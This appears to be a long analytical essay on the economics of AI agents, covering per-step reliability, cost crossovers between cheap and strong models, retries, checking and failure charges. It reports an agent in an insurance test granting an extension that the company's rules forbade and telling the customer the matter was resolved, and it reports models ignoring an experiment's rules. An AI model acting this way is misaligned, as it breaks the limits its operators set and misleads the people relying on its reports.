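Small models can do about as well as large ones on a single step and still fail much sooner on a long task. In the running-total experiment, Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the larger ones stayed accurate for significantly more turns. Even the best, Qwen3 32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it answered without reasoning.

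Siraj and Barbati measured the per-step reliability of 15 open-weight models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, on two tasks. In one, the agent kept the running total of an order. In the other, it changed a customer's account and had to choose the right tool and details, often by referring back to earlier requests. Each model did 15 runs of 150 steps on each task. The table shows four models, all developed by Alibaba. The last two columns apply the compounding formula to the measured reliability.

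| Model | Order total, per step | Account changes, per step | 20 account changes | 50 account changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 91.8% | 83.5% | 3% | 0.01% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 98.0% | 91.5% | 17% | 1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 99.8% | 94.8% | 34% | 7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.95% | 98.8% | 78% | 54% |

The largest model is 1.2 times as likely as the smallest to succeed at one account change, and nearly 30 times as likely to succeed at 20. The projections for 50 steps are rough, but only six of the 15 models completed any run of that length. In the order task, several mid-sized models made mistakes later than they would have at a constant error rate, so short tests made them look more reliable than they were on long runs.

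Size is an imperfect guide to reliability. GLM-4 9B got 94.4% of steps right in the order task, while Llama 3.2 3B, a third of its size, got 98.8%. Qwen3 14B was no better than Qwen3 8B on the same task. Across Mittal's six open models, which ranged from about one billion to 671 billion parameters, the correlation between per-step reliability and the logarithm of size was only 0.36, so size accounted for about an eighth of the variation. A seller would learn more by testing a cheap model on the intended job than by looking up its size.

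Mittal's hardest task required the agent to follow a hidden chain of links, inspecting each one to find the next. Seven of the nine models always succeeded with two links, although the paper's text says eight did. With eight links, the three largest open models succeeded 67% to 87% of the time, while models with seven or eight billion parameters succeeded at most 13% of the time. With 16 links, no model exceeded 33%, and a seven-billion-parameter model scored highest. All nine models are well behind the current frontier. A more serious flaw is that the paper reports an average per-step reliability of 0.61 but projects 42% success over eight steps (0.61 to the eighth power is about 2%), so its measured scores are more useful than its projections.

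In those scores, the larger models' lead grows as tasks get longer, then shrinks once they also start to fail. The compounding formula predicts the same pattern. For models with per-step reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.99, the gap between their success rates widens to 54 percentage points at about 40 steps, then narrows to 36 points at 100 steps and 5 points at 300. The ratio of the higher success rate to the lower one keeps growing with the number of steps.

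When an agent can retry freely, the ratio between the two models' success rates determines how many more attempts the cheaper model needs. The difference between those rates matters when the agent gets only one attempt per job, because it determines how much more often the stronger model earns money. On a 300-step job, the stronger model is far more likely to succeed than the cheaper one, but it still earns nothing 95% of the time.

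## The task length at which the stronger model becomes the cheaper one

When retries are free and anyone can recognise a success, a cheaper model can fail most of the time and still cost less per success. But each extra step lowers its success rate relative to the stronger model's, so on a long enough task the stronger model costs less per success. Siraj and Barbati's main result is a formula for the crossover length, at which the two models cost the same per success.

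### The crossover formula

Suppose each step costs the agent an amount a. An attempt at an n-step job then costs a·n and succeeds with probability rⁿ, so the cost per success is

a·n / rⁿ

Write a₁ and r₁ for the cheaper model and a₂ and r₂ for the stronger one. Their costs per success are equal when (r₂/r₁)ⁿ = a₂/a₁, and taking logarithms gives the crossover length:

n* = ln(a₂/a₁) / ln(r₂/r₁)

In Siraj and Barbati's example, the weaker model gets each step right 95% of the time and the stronger one 99%, but the weaker one uses a tenth as much energy per step. The same arithmetic applies to money. The stronger model becomes cheaper when a task is longer than ln 10 / ln(0.99/0.95) = 2.303/0.0412, or about 56 steps. The table compares the two models on shorter and longer tasks, assuming a step costs one cent on the weaker model and ten cents on the stronger one.

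| Steps | Cheaper model succeeds | Stronger model succeeds | Cheaper model, cost per success | Stronger model, cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 82% | $0.56 | $2.45 |
| 56 | 6% | 57% | $9.90 | $9.83 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | $169 | $27 |

The crossover length grows only with the logarithm of the price ratio. A tenfold price advantage is the same on a job of any length, but the reliability gap reduces that advantage by a factor of 1.042 at every step, and these factors multiply. The crossover comes when their product reaches ten, at 56 steps. A further tenfold price cut for the cheaper model raises the required product to 100, which takes only twice as many steps, or 112.

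Raising the cheaper model's per-step reliability from 95% to 97% would have almost exactly the same effect as that price cut. When the two models are close in reliability, a small measurement error can change the result a lot. The crossover is 227 steps if the cheaper model's reliability is 98% and 455 if it is 98.5%, so an error of half a percentage point can double the estimate.

### The crossover in human working time

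The same argument works with half-lives. Let k be the running cost per human-hour of work, meaning what the agent spends on an attempt divided by the time a skilled person would need for the task. If the failure rate is constant, the cost per success on a task of length t is k·t·2^(t/h), and the crossover is

t* = log₂(k₂/k₁) / (1/h₁ − 1/h₂)

If the cheaper model has a half-life of one hour and the stronger model has a half-life of four hours and eight times the price, they break even at a task length of 3 / (1 − 0.25) = 4 hours. At that length, the cheaper model succeeds in 1 of 16 attempts and the stronger one in 8 of 16, which offsets its eightfold price.

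The crossover depends mostly on the cheaper model's half-life. Even if the stronger model never failed, the crossover would only fall from four hours to three. The shape of the curve also matters: under the Weibull curve with k = 0.6, where success falls more slowly on long tasks, the crossover for the same two models would be about 16 hours.

Claude Fable 5.2 costs about 61 times as much as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the 50-step job priced earlier. Assume that its half-life is ten times as long, roughly what a one-year lead would mean at the recent pace of progress, and that both models have constant failure rates. Their costs per success would then be equal at a task length of 6.6 Flash half-lives, where Flash succeeds about 1% of the time. An agent using Flash at that length would have to tell the one good result from 99 bad ones, and the cost of checking will usually make Fable the cheaper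 choice on much shorter tasks.

### A test with 15 models

Siraj and Barbati tested the formula in the pilot study that supplied the per-step reliabilities for order totals and account changes in the previous section. They ran the 15 models one at a time on a single graphics card with 16 GB of memory and measured the card's power draw 20 times a second. They also recorded whether each step was right, so one run gives the outcome and energy use for a task of any length up to 150 steps.

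The table gives the energy per completed task, failed attempts included, in kilojoules. "None" means that no run got that far without a mistake.

| Model | Order total, 20 steps | Order total, 50 steps | Account changes, 20 steps | Account changes, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.5 | None |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.4 | 1.8 | 3.7 | None |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.3 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 48.4 |
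| Ministral 3 8B | 2.1 | 6.4 | 1.8 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 4.2 | 11.0 | 4.2 | 12.2 |

In the order task, Llama 3.2 3B used the least energy from three steps to about 100, and Qwen3 8B used the least beyond that. The 27-billion-parameter model did not use the least energy at any length up to 150 steps. The account changes were harder, and the two larger sizes became the most energy-efficient at much shorter lengths. A 3-billion-parameter model used the least energy from about 20 steps, an 8-billion one from about 30, and the 27-billion one from 50 to 60.

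The paper's abstract illustrates the reversal with two different pairs of models. At 20 order steps, the 3-billion-parameter model used a tenth of the energy of the 27-billion one, and at 100 steps the 1.7-billion model used almost four times as much as the 8-billion one. The second pair, Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 8B, also shows the reversal on its own. The smaller model used less than half as much energy as the larger at 20 steps, about 60% as much at 50, and 39 kJ against 10.4 kJ at 100. The formula gives a crossover at about 61 steps for this pair.

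Some models were a poor choice at every length, because another model was at least as reliable and used no more energy or time per step. Siraj and Barbati could discard four of the 15 models in the order task and five in the account task for this reason. In the account task, for example, Ministral 3 3B was a better choice than Qwen3 8B, a model more than twice its size.

There were 88 observed energy crossovers across all the remaining pairs. For 72 of them, the length given by the formula fell inside the 95% interval around the observed length. The median error was small, at nine steps in the order task and four in the account task. Eight of the 16 misses involved a model that ran out of successful runs before it reached the predicted length, and four involved pairs with nearly equal reliability.

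This is a fairly weak test of the formula. With only 15 runs per model, the intervals are wide. For Ministral 3 8B and Qwen3.8 27B, the formula predicts a crossover at 55 steps, with an interval from 23 to 88. Siraj and Barbati also predicted the crossovers from the same runs in which they observed them. They say this shows that the formula describes the data, but that it has yet to be tested on new tasks. In a small inconsistency, they write that no crossover predicted beyond 150 steps appeared, but their results list one predicted at 174 steps and observed at 112.

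The formula also assumes that the ranking of two models reverses only once as tasks get longer. Of 188 comparisons of energy or time, 129 showed one reversal within 150 steps, 11 showed none, and 48 showed more than one. Most of the repeated reversals came from nearly tied pairs, where the choice hardly matters, or from a small model that sometimes failed at the first step.

The approach picked a model within 10% of the lowest energy use at 136 of the 150 lengths in the order task. Always using the largest model typically took four times as much energy as the best choice. Always using the smallest, Qwen3 0.6B, took 3.5 times as much on the lengths it could manage, which went no higher than 32 steps.

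For an agent that has to pay its way, the pilot's main limit is that it measured energy, not money. Energy use is a close guide to cost for an agent that runs its own hardware, but a company that sells tokens sets prices for its own reasons, and the ratio between two models' prices can be much larger than the ratio between their energy use. Qwen3.8 27B used nearly nine times as much energy per account change as Qwen3 1.7B, which puts the crossover at 28 steps under the formula. A price ratio of 61, as between Fable 5.2 and V4.1 Flash, would put it at 54 steps.

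The other limits are harder to correct for. The largest model had 27 billion parameters, far fewer than V4.1 Flash. Both tasks were synthetic, with one right answer at each step, and a single mistake counted as failure even if the agent could have fixed it later.

### When costs grow, or failures show early

The formula uses a fixed cost per step, but an agent reads a longer record at each step, so later steps cost more. If both models' costs grow at the same rate, the growth cancels out of their cost ratio and the crossover stays the same. Doubling the 50-step job to 100 steps raises its cost from $2.43 to $5.80 on Fable 5.2 and from 4.0 to 9.3 cents on V4.1 Flash, so the ratio only goes from 61 to 62. GPT-6.2 Astra charges more for cached text, so its ratio to V4.1 Flash rises from 76 to 85. That moves the crossover by only about 3%, because the crossover depends on the logarithm of the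 ratio.

Growth was less even in Siraj and Barbati's pilot, where energy per step over 150 steps rose up to fourfold for the smallest models and by a quarter or less for the largest. The crossover comes sooner than the first few steps would suggest if the less reliable model's costs grow faster, and later if the more reliable model's do. If the more reliable model's costs grow fast enough, the less reliable model can become cheaper overall again on very long jobs.

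Catching failures early helps the cheaper model more. So far each failed attempt has run to the end, but an agent that notices its mistake at once can stop and start again. An attempt then lasts (1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r) steps on average, and the cost per success falls to

a·(r⁻ⁿ − 1) / (1 − r)

In the example with reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.99 and a tenfold price ratio, stopping each attempt at the first mistake moves the crossover from 56 steps to about 81. The cheaper model gains more because it fails more often and usually sooner, so stopping avoids more of the cost of each failed attempt. The gain depends on mistakes being clearly detectable.

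### The longest job that pays

The crossover length shows which of two models is cheaper, but on a long job both may cost more than the customer would pay. Suppose a skilled person would do the work for a wage of w an hour, so the customer will pay at most w·t for a task of length t. With a constant failure rate, the agent's cost per success is k·t·2^(t/h), and it covers its costs only on jobs shorter than

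t_max = h × log₂(w/k)

If the wage is $120 an hour and the agent costs $15 per human-hour of work, the wage is eight times the agent's cost, and the longest job on which the agent breaks even is three half-lives. At that length it succeeds on one attempt in eight, so on average it spends the whole payment on attempts.

Doubling the half-life doubles the length of the longest profitable job, while halving the running cost adds only one half-life to it and halving the pay subtracts one. In the example, the running cost would have to fall from $15 to under $2 to lengthen that job as much as one doubling of the half-life does. METR (2026) estimated that the 50% time horizon doubled every 89 days for models since 2024, and few prices fall eightfold in that time.

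The table applies the formula to three horizons, with the same wage and running cost. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, twice its estimate for GPT-5.2 two months earlier. The 16 hours in the last row is METR's lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview. The right-hand columns add the cost of having a person check every attempt, assuming each check takes a fifth of the time that person would need to do the job.

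| 50% horizon | Constant rate | Weibull (k = 0.6) | Constant rate, with checking | Weibull, with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 18 hours | 37 hours | 10 hours | 13 hours |
| 12 hours | 36 hours | 75 hours | 19 hours | 27 hours |
| 16 hours | 48 hours | 100 hours | 26 hours | 36 hours |

When checking is free, the longest profitable job is twice as long if success falls more slowly than a constant failure rate implies, because it remains worthwhile to retry jobs well beyond the horizon. But each retry needs checking, and at $120 an hour the checker costs $24 per human-hour of work, more than the computing. Including that cost brings the longest profitable job much closer to the horizon under either assumption, and the choice between them matters less. Even free computing wouldn't remove this limit. With a 16-hour horizon, it would raise the constant-rate figure only from 26 hours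 to 37.

The horizons are very uncertain. Lee reports that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, which would put the longest job that pays, at a constant rate and with free checking, anywhere from 15 to 198 hours. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say the capabilities they test are getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse when the work needed judgement, and they designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. An agent that sells such work should expect a shorter half-life than the table assumes, and its work would probably take longer to check.

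The running cost of $15 is invented, and real costs vary widely. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) derives hourly costs from a METR chart of how models' horizons grow with the money spent on each task. At its most economical point, each model cost between $0.40 and $40 per human-hour of work, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Models cost far more at their longest horizons. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, and OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. At $120 or $350 an hour, the agent loses money on every job, because each attempt costs at least as much as the human's wage and half the attempts fail.

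This is a serious problem for the formula, which treats k and h as separate. If a model needs a large budget to reach its published horizon, combining that horizon with a low running cost will give an estimate that is too optimistic. Ord's highest figures are probably too high, though. He warns that METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's models from those of an older, expensive one, and that the true costs could be several times lower. Dividing a budget by the horizon may also overstate what a typical task costs, because the budget has to cover the longest tasks the model completes.

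Current token prices suggest much lower costs, at least for an economical agent. If the 50-step job would take a person an hour, Fable 5.2 costs $2.43 per human-hour of work and V4.1 Flash costs $0.04. The longest profitable job is then 5.6 half-lives for Fable and 11.6 for V4.1 Flash. But if V4.1 Flash's half-life is a tenth as long as Fable's, Fable's longest profitable job is still nearly five times as long as V4.1 Flash's. At its limit, V4.1 Flash would need about 3,000 attempts per success. Neither limit is realistic, because on jobs near those lengths customers would lose patience long before the agent ran out of money.

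METR has also measured something close to this limit directly. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement, with the agent cheaper below it and the human cheaper above. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Using interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates, it estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each one-percent gain in speed, a figure it calls very uncertain.

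Six models then worked on an already highly tuned version of the program, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, $3,300 buys about 22 hours of human work. That is in the same range as the table's figures with checking, but it comes from one unusual task on which progress was already difficult.

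### Splitting a long job

An agent can avoid much of the compounding by dividing a long job into short pieces, checking each one, and redoing only those that fail. Siraj and Barbati recommend this because short tasks favour smaller models. In their example, the smaller model costs one cent a step and the stronger one ten cents, and a 100-step job costs $169 per success on the smaller model and $27 on the stronger one. Splitting the job into ten pieces of ten steps, with free and perfect checks, lowers those costs to $1.67 and $11.06, which makes the smaller model the cheaper choice.

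The saving comes from checking the pieces. Without checks, all ten still have to be right, and with a constant failure rate the chance of that is the same as if the task had not been split. The chance would be lower if agents became more reliable as they got further into a task, because a fresh agent would start each piece without that gain. Zhao's analysis of METR's records found no evidence that agents improve in this way.

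Checks therefore need to be cheap. Suppose every attempt at a piece needs a $1 check. The cheaper model then does best with pieces of about 17 steps and the stronger one with pieces of about 27, and the whole job costs $16.50 with the cheaper model and $18.00 with the stronger one. If a check costs $2, the job costs $30.50 with the cheaper model and $22.30 with the stronger one, so the stronger model again costs less overall. At $120 an hour, $2 pays for one minute of a person's time. Splitting can therefore make the cheaper model the better choice on long jobs, but mostly where a program does the checking.

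Splitting also reduces how much the agent reads. It reads 10.9 million tokens if it does the 100-step version of the job priced earlier in a single run, but 1.9 million if it does the job in ten separate runs of ten steps. Part of that reduction is lost because each new run needs notes on what the earlier ones did, and dividing the job takes planning.

Those notes are also a new source of mistakes. If they leave out an earlier decision, a piece can pass its own check and still not fit the others. If each of the nine handovers had a 2% chance of losing something that no check would catch, one in six finished jobs would be wrong. The risk is smallest when no piece depends on another, as in converting 100 files or labelling 100 images. A long report or the design of a large program is much harder to divide, because the agent may not learn what an early piece should have contained until it reaches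 a later one.

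## Failed work: retries, checking and penalties

If a coding agent's program crashes in testing, the agent loses only the cost of that attempt. If the tests miss the fault and the customer finds it, the agent loses the payment and perhaps the customer. If the program has already deleted the customer's records, the agent may owe far more than the job would have paid. The same coding mistake can cause any of these losses, so a cheap model that fails often can afford its failures only if testing catches them.

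### The break-even success rate

Let F be the failure charge, meaning what a delivered failure costs beyond the attempt itself, such as compensation, repairs or lost future work. Refunding the price adds nothing to F here, because it only leaves the agent unpaid, which the formula already assumes for a failed job. The average profit per attempt is

pV − (1 − p)F − c

Setting this to zero and solving for p gives the break-even success rate:

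p = (c + F) / (V + F)

The cheaper of the two invented models succeeds 40% of the time at $0.10 per attempt, and the stronger one 80% of the time at $2. If each success pays $20 and failures carry no charge, the cheaper model breaks even at a success rate of 0.5% and the stronger one at 10%. With a $20 charge for each failure, those rates rise to about 50% and 55%. The cheaper model then loses $4.10 per attempt on average, while the stronger one still earns $10.

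Cutting the cheaper model's price would not help, because the model would need a 50% success rate even if it ran for free. The cheaper model stops making money once the charge passes about $13, and the stronger model stops making money once the charge passes $70.

The failure charge also changes which model is better on badly paid work. The stronger model does better whenever the payment plus the charge (V + F) exceeds $4.75. Without the charge, the payment alone had to exceed that amount. On a $1 job with a $5 failure charge, both models lose money, $2.20 per attempt for the stronger one and $2.70 for the cheaper one, so the agent should turn the job down.

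Charging an agent for failures reduces the maximum length of job it can profitably take. If the charge equals the payment, the agent has to succeed at least half the time, so with a constant failure rate it can't profit from jobs longer than one half-life, however little it spends on computing. A charge of nine times the payment requires 90% success and reduces the limit to about a seventh of a half-life. With free retries and free checking, the limits were 5.6 half-lives for Claude Fable 5.2 and 11.6 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

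### Irreversible actions

An agent that sends a payment to the wrong account may not get a second attempt. Siraj and Barbati calculate how long a task can be if the agent must succeed at least 90% of the time on a single attempt. A model that gets 95% of steps right can be given tasks of up to two steps, and one that gets 99% right can be given tasks of up to ten. If the agent had three attempts, each would need only a 54% chance of success.

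In their pilot, this requirement limited Llama 3.2 3B to about nine steps of the order task, Qwen3 8B to 52 and Qwen3.8 27B to 230. A smaller model always used less energy per success on that task, but only the largest was reliable enough for irreversible jobs of about 112 to 230 steps. On the harder account changes, no model met the requirement beyond about nine steps. Siraj and Barbati recommend changing the task in such cases, for example by having a person confirm each irreversible step.

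Retrying a failed action can itself cause irreversible harm. A tool may send a customer's message but fail before confirming that it did, so an agent that tries again sends the message twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tested a program that checks whether the action has already happened before allowing a retry. Duplicates fell significantly in every setting tested, although the program can still be wrong if its information is out of date. This kind of fix requires no change to the model, so an agent running on a cheap model can use it too.

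### Retrying the same job

When the agent can catch its own failures before delivery, it can try again. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^K

The cheaper model succeeds 64% of the time within two attempts, 78% within three and 87% within four, so it needs up to four attempts to beat the stronger model's success rate on a single attempt. A lower limit on attempts means fewer finished jobs, but Siraj and Barbati show that it does not change the cost per success. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, an agent limited to K attempts makes (1 − (1 − p)^K)/p of them on average. Dividing their cost by the chance of success within the limit, 1 − (1 − p)^K, gives c/p for any K.

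Real agents gain much less from retrying than they would if their attempts were independent. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) makes this comparison for three coding agents. USEagent solved 33.2% of its problems in one attempt and 49.5% within five, but five independent attempts would have solved 86.7%. OpenHands went from 26.8% to 44.1%, when independent attempts would have reached 79.0%.

Both agents started afresh on each attempt, so the likely cause is the mix of easy and hard problems, not their earlier mistakes. If an agent solved half of the problems two-thirds of the time and never solved the rest, it would solve 33% on the first attempt and just under 50% within five, almost exactly USEagent's result. Its third attempt would add about four percentage points and its fifth less than half a point.

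The third agent, Verdent, kept its failed attempts in its record. It solved 76.1% of problems on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, it would have solved 98.6% within three. Yang attributes the shortfall to old mistakes misleading new attempts. This is plausible, since models do worse after errors in their record, but the evidence is weak. The figures come from the company that makes the agent, Yang's model has a free parameter that he fits to the 81.2%, and a few very hard problems would produce the same shortfall.

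Starting over is probably safer. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that after an agent had condensed its record a few times to make room, a long session improved no faster than a series of independent attempts.

Taking over a failed attempt can be harder still. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) saved the state of 12 computer tasks that an agent had failed. Three GPT-5.6 models then tried to rescue each one by retrying, verifying the current result or handing over to a replacement agent. The option that looked best in one set of runs succeeded in later runs only 1.4% of the time with Luna, 4.5% with Terra and 8.3% with Sol. These rates probably understate what the models could do, because in 487 of the 864 runs the model did not follow the experiment's rules. Still, an agent's usual success rate is not a good estimate of how often it will repair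 its failures.

### What small models achieved with many attempts

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known case for using cheap models with many retries. It tested models with up to 10,000 attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs with tests, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt.

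They also compared costs on the same 300 faults, using the same agent software. The last column shows the total cost divided by the number of faults solved.

| Model | Attempts per fault | Solved | Total cost | Cost per solved fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 | $0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 | $0.54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 | $0.64 |

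The cheap model solved more faults for less than a third of the cost, counting all five attempts at each fault. These models are now obsolete, but the comparison shows that a cheap model can cost less and solve more when a program checks the work.

The returns from repeated attempts shrink quickly. If the attempts had been independent and all the faults equally hard, 250 attempts would have solved nearly all of them. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes the slower growth to problems that a model almost never solves. Some tasks remain unsolved even after many attempts. The small Pythia models solved none of a set of competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts.

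The results were much worse without an automatic checker. On school competition maths, Llama 3 8B produced at least one right answer to 82.9% of problems within 100 attempts, and to 98.4% within 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried to pick the right answer by majority vote, and with a second model of about the same size that scored each answer. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts improved the share of problems answered correctly from 40.5% to 41.4% at best. The extra attempts added so little because these methods often failed to pick a right answer when there was one.

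### Checks that miss failures

Tests are imperfect too. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different results for the same program. In the competitive programming set, the tests rejected some correct solutions to 35 of 122 problems. When a test rejects good work, the agent only has to try again, but bad work that passes goes to a customer.

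*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured how often incorrect programs pass tests. The study let models retry short programming tasks until a program passed the ordinary tests, then ran a much larger hidden set of tests on it. Weaker models' programs passed the ordinary tests but failed the hidden ones more often than stronger models' programs did. Several of the weaker models could not have matched the accuracy of one GPT-4o attempt with any number of retries, because too many of the programs that passed were wrong.

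The researchers then gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong one that passed. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the main test, even though attempts were free. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts. Further attempts lowered the total value because the models solved the easy tasks early, and the programs that eventually passed on hard tasks were more often wrong. The tasks were short and the models are old, so the exact numbers may not apply to current agents, but the problem exists wherever a check can miss failures.

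A small miss rate is enough to change which of the two invented models earns more. The table gives the profit per job at a payment of $20, assuming that attempts are independent and, in the last three rows, that the agent retries until an attempt passes the check.

| How the agent or customer finds failures | Cheaper model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Customer rejects the only attempt, no charge | $7.90 | $14.00 |
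| Customer rejects the only attempt, $20 charge | −$4.10 | $10.00 |
| Free and perfect check before delivery | $19.75 | $17.50 |
| Free check that misses one failure in ten, $20 charge | $14.57 | $16.59 |
| Perfect check that costs $5 per attempt | $7.25 | $11.25 |

With a $20 charge, the cheaper model earns more only if the check misses fewer than about one failure in 20. If the check is perfect, the cheaper model earns more only if each check costs less than $1.80, which pays for 54 seconds of a person's time at $120 an hour.

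### What review and rework cost

Professional work takes much longer than 54 seconds to check. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, collected tasks such as reports, spreadsheets and slide decks from professionals in 44 occupations. Each of the 220 tasks in its main test took a professional 404 minutes on average, worth $361 at typical wages. Other experts compared the models' work with the professional's without being told which was which. Assessing a piece of work took them 109 minutes on average, worth $86.

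The researchers used these figures to estimate the cost of trying a model before doing the work by hand. The person pays for the model's attempt, reviews the result and does the whole task if the model's version is not better than the professional's. If w is the model's win rate, M its cost, R the cost of review and H the cost of the human work, the average cost is

M + R + (1 − w)H

The table applies this formula to the study's averages and also shows the cost if the person keeps asking the model for new versions until one is good enough.

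| Model | Win rate | Model's cost | One try, then redo | Retry until good enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | $0.07 | $402 | $689 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | $0.29 | $342 | $297 |
| o3 | 35.2% | $0.75 | $321 | $246 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | $0.76 | $307 | $222 |

GPT-4o costs a tenth as much to run as GPT-5, but using it adds $41 to the cost of a task, while using GPT-5 saves $54. Review costs over 100 times as much as running GPT-5, so the models' prices hardly affect the result. Even a free model has to win at least 24% of the time to save anything under either method, because each review costs 24% as much as doing the task.

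The same figures suggest that a customer who reviews each delivery and pays only for good ones could offer up to about $140 for GPT-5's work and $65 for o4-mini's. GPT-4o's work would not be worth reviewing even if it were free. An agent using a weaker model therefore gets paid less often, and it also earns less for each accepted job because the customer has to review more rejected work to find a good piece. But at $140 per accepted job, an agent using GPT-5 would average about $54 profit per attempt after 76 cents of computing, so review costs do not rule out a good business.

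These estimates probably undervalue the models. A customer may need only acceptable work, and when experts re-examined GPT-5's losing work, they rated only about 29% of it as bad or catastrophic. Patwardhan and colleagues also point out that a person would explain what went wrong before asking for a new version and get faster at reviewing. They left out the cost of reviewing human work, although firms often review that too.

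The calculation leaves out the large cost of catastrophic failures. About 3% of the ratings of GPT-5's failures were "catastrophic", meaning the work would be harmful or dangerously wrong if someone used it. If that share held for all the work that did not win, about one delivery in 55 would be catastrophic. An average loss of $20,000 from each would cancel the entire value of the work.

### Can a model check the work instead?

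At these prices, an agent has a strong reason to have a model do the checking. This works for faults that are easy to see. Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to turn its finished files into images and inspect them before delivery. It then inspected its work in 97% of runs, up from 15%. Black squares, which had spoiled more than half of its PDFs, disappeared, and severe formatting errors in its slides fell from 86% to 64%. Experts preferred its work five percentage points more often, which is a useful gain, but the work was still far from reliable.

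Deciding whether the content is right is harder. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) had agents attempt varied tasks several times and then choose one attempt. More attempts made it more likely that at least one was right, but the agents often failed to choose it. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports scores that GPT-5.6 Luna gave to 180 recorded runs of 36 computer tasks. Each task had both successful and failed runs. The median gap in score was 0.049, and the gap was below 0.02 on 14 tasks. With scores this close, a little noise could change which run the agent delivers.

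Suppose a second cheap model checks the first, costs another 10 cents and judges correctly two times in three, whether the work is good or bad. If the agent retries until something passes, 57% of its deliveries are good, up from 40%. With a failure charge of $20, it would go from losing $4.10 per job to earning about $2.40. The stronger model still earns more, at $10 per job without a check and about $12 with the same check.

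The example assumes that the checker's mistakes are independent of the worker's. But two copies of the same model may misread a customer's request in the same way, and then the checker will approve work it should reject. Using a different model as the checker might help, as would giving the checker evidence that the worker did not produce, such as the customer's own tests or the original records. The agent could also hand a rejected job to a stronger model, but it would still depend on the checker to reject the right jobs.

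### Reputation as a failure charge

Some of the cost of bad work comes later, when the customer doesn't return. Suppose a satisfied customer brings another $20 job nine times in ten, and a dissatisfied one never comes back. If W is the average profit from a new customer and q is the chance that a satisfied one returns, then W = pV − c + pqW, so

W = (pV − c) / (1 − pq)

A new customer is worth $12.34 to an agent using the cheaper model and $50 to one using the stronger model. The agent with the stronger model earns 77% more per job but four times as much per customer, because it keeps each customer for an average of 3.6 jobs instead of 1.6. If finding a customer costs $15, the agent with the cheaper model loses money, even though it makes $7.90 per job.

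In this example, each failure costs the agent qW in future profit, or $11 with the cheaper model and $45 with the stronger one. A bad public review increases this loss because other customers see it. If the review loses the agent two later jobs that would have earned $14 each, the loss grows by $28.

Running many copies makes this worse. Ten copies of the cheaper model earned $474 an hour in the earlier calculation, but they would also deliver 36 failures an hour, and a marketplace would probably suspend the account well before the day ended. A high average can hide this kind of unreliability, so some benchmarks count a task as solved only if the agent succeeds in every one of several trials.

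An agent with a new account has little reputation to lose, so it loses less when it fails. Customers know this, and may pay an unknown seller less or give it only jobs where a failure would do little harm. A cheap model has its best chance of breaking even on these jobs.

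## What cheap and expensive models cost per finished task

Several studies from 2026 recorded how much real models cost to run on a set of tasks and how often the models succeeded, so these results can replace the two invented models. The cheapest model had the lowest cost per success in some studies and close to the highest in others, depending mainly on how often it failed.

### Business tasks with a simulated customer

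*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks in online retail, hotel booking, car insurance and the internal support desks of a bank and a consulting firm. In each task, the agent gets a customer's request, the company's rules, and tools that read and change its records. A language model plays the customer and gives more details only if the agent asks. At the end, a program compares the records with what they should contain, and any missing, wrong or extra change counts as a failure. Each model attempted each task 20 times.

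In one failed attempt, a customer asked for more time to pay an overdue insurance bill. She had already received two extensions in the past year, the most the rules allowed. The agent looked this up, granted a third extension and told her the matter was resolved. No tool returned an error, so a company using this agent might not have noticed the mistake until much later.

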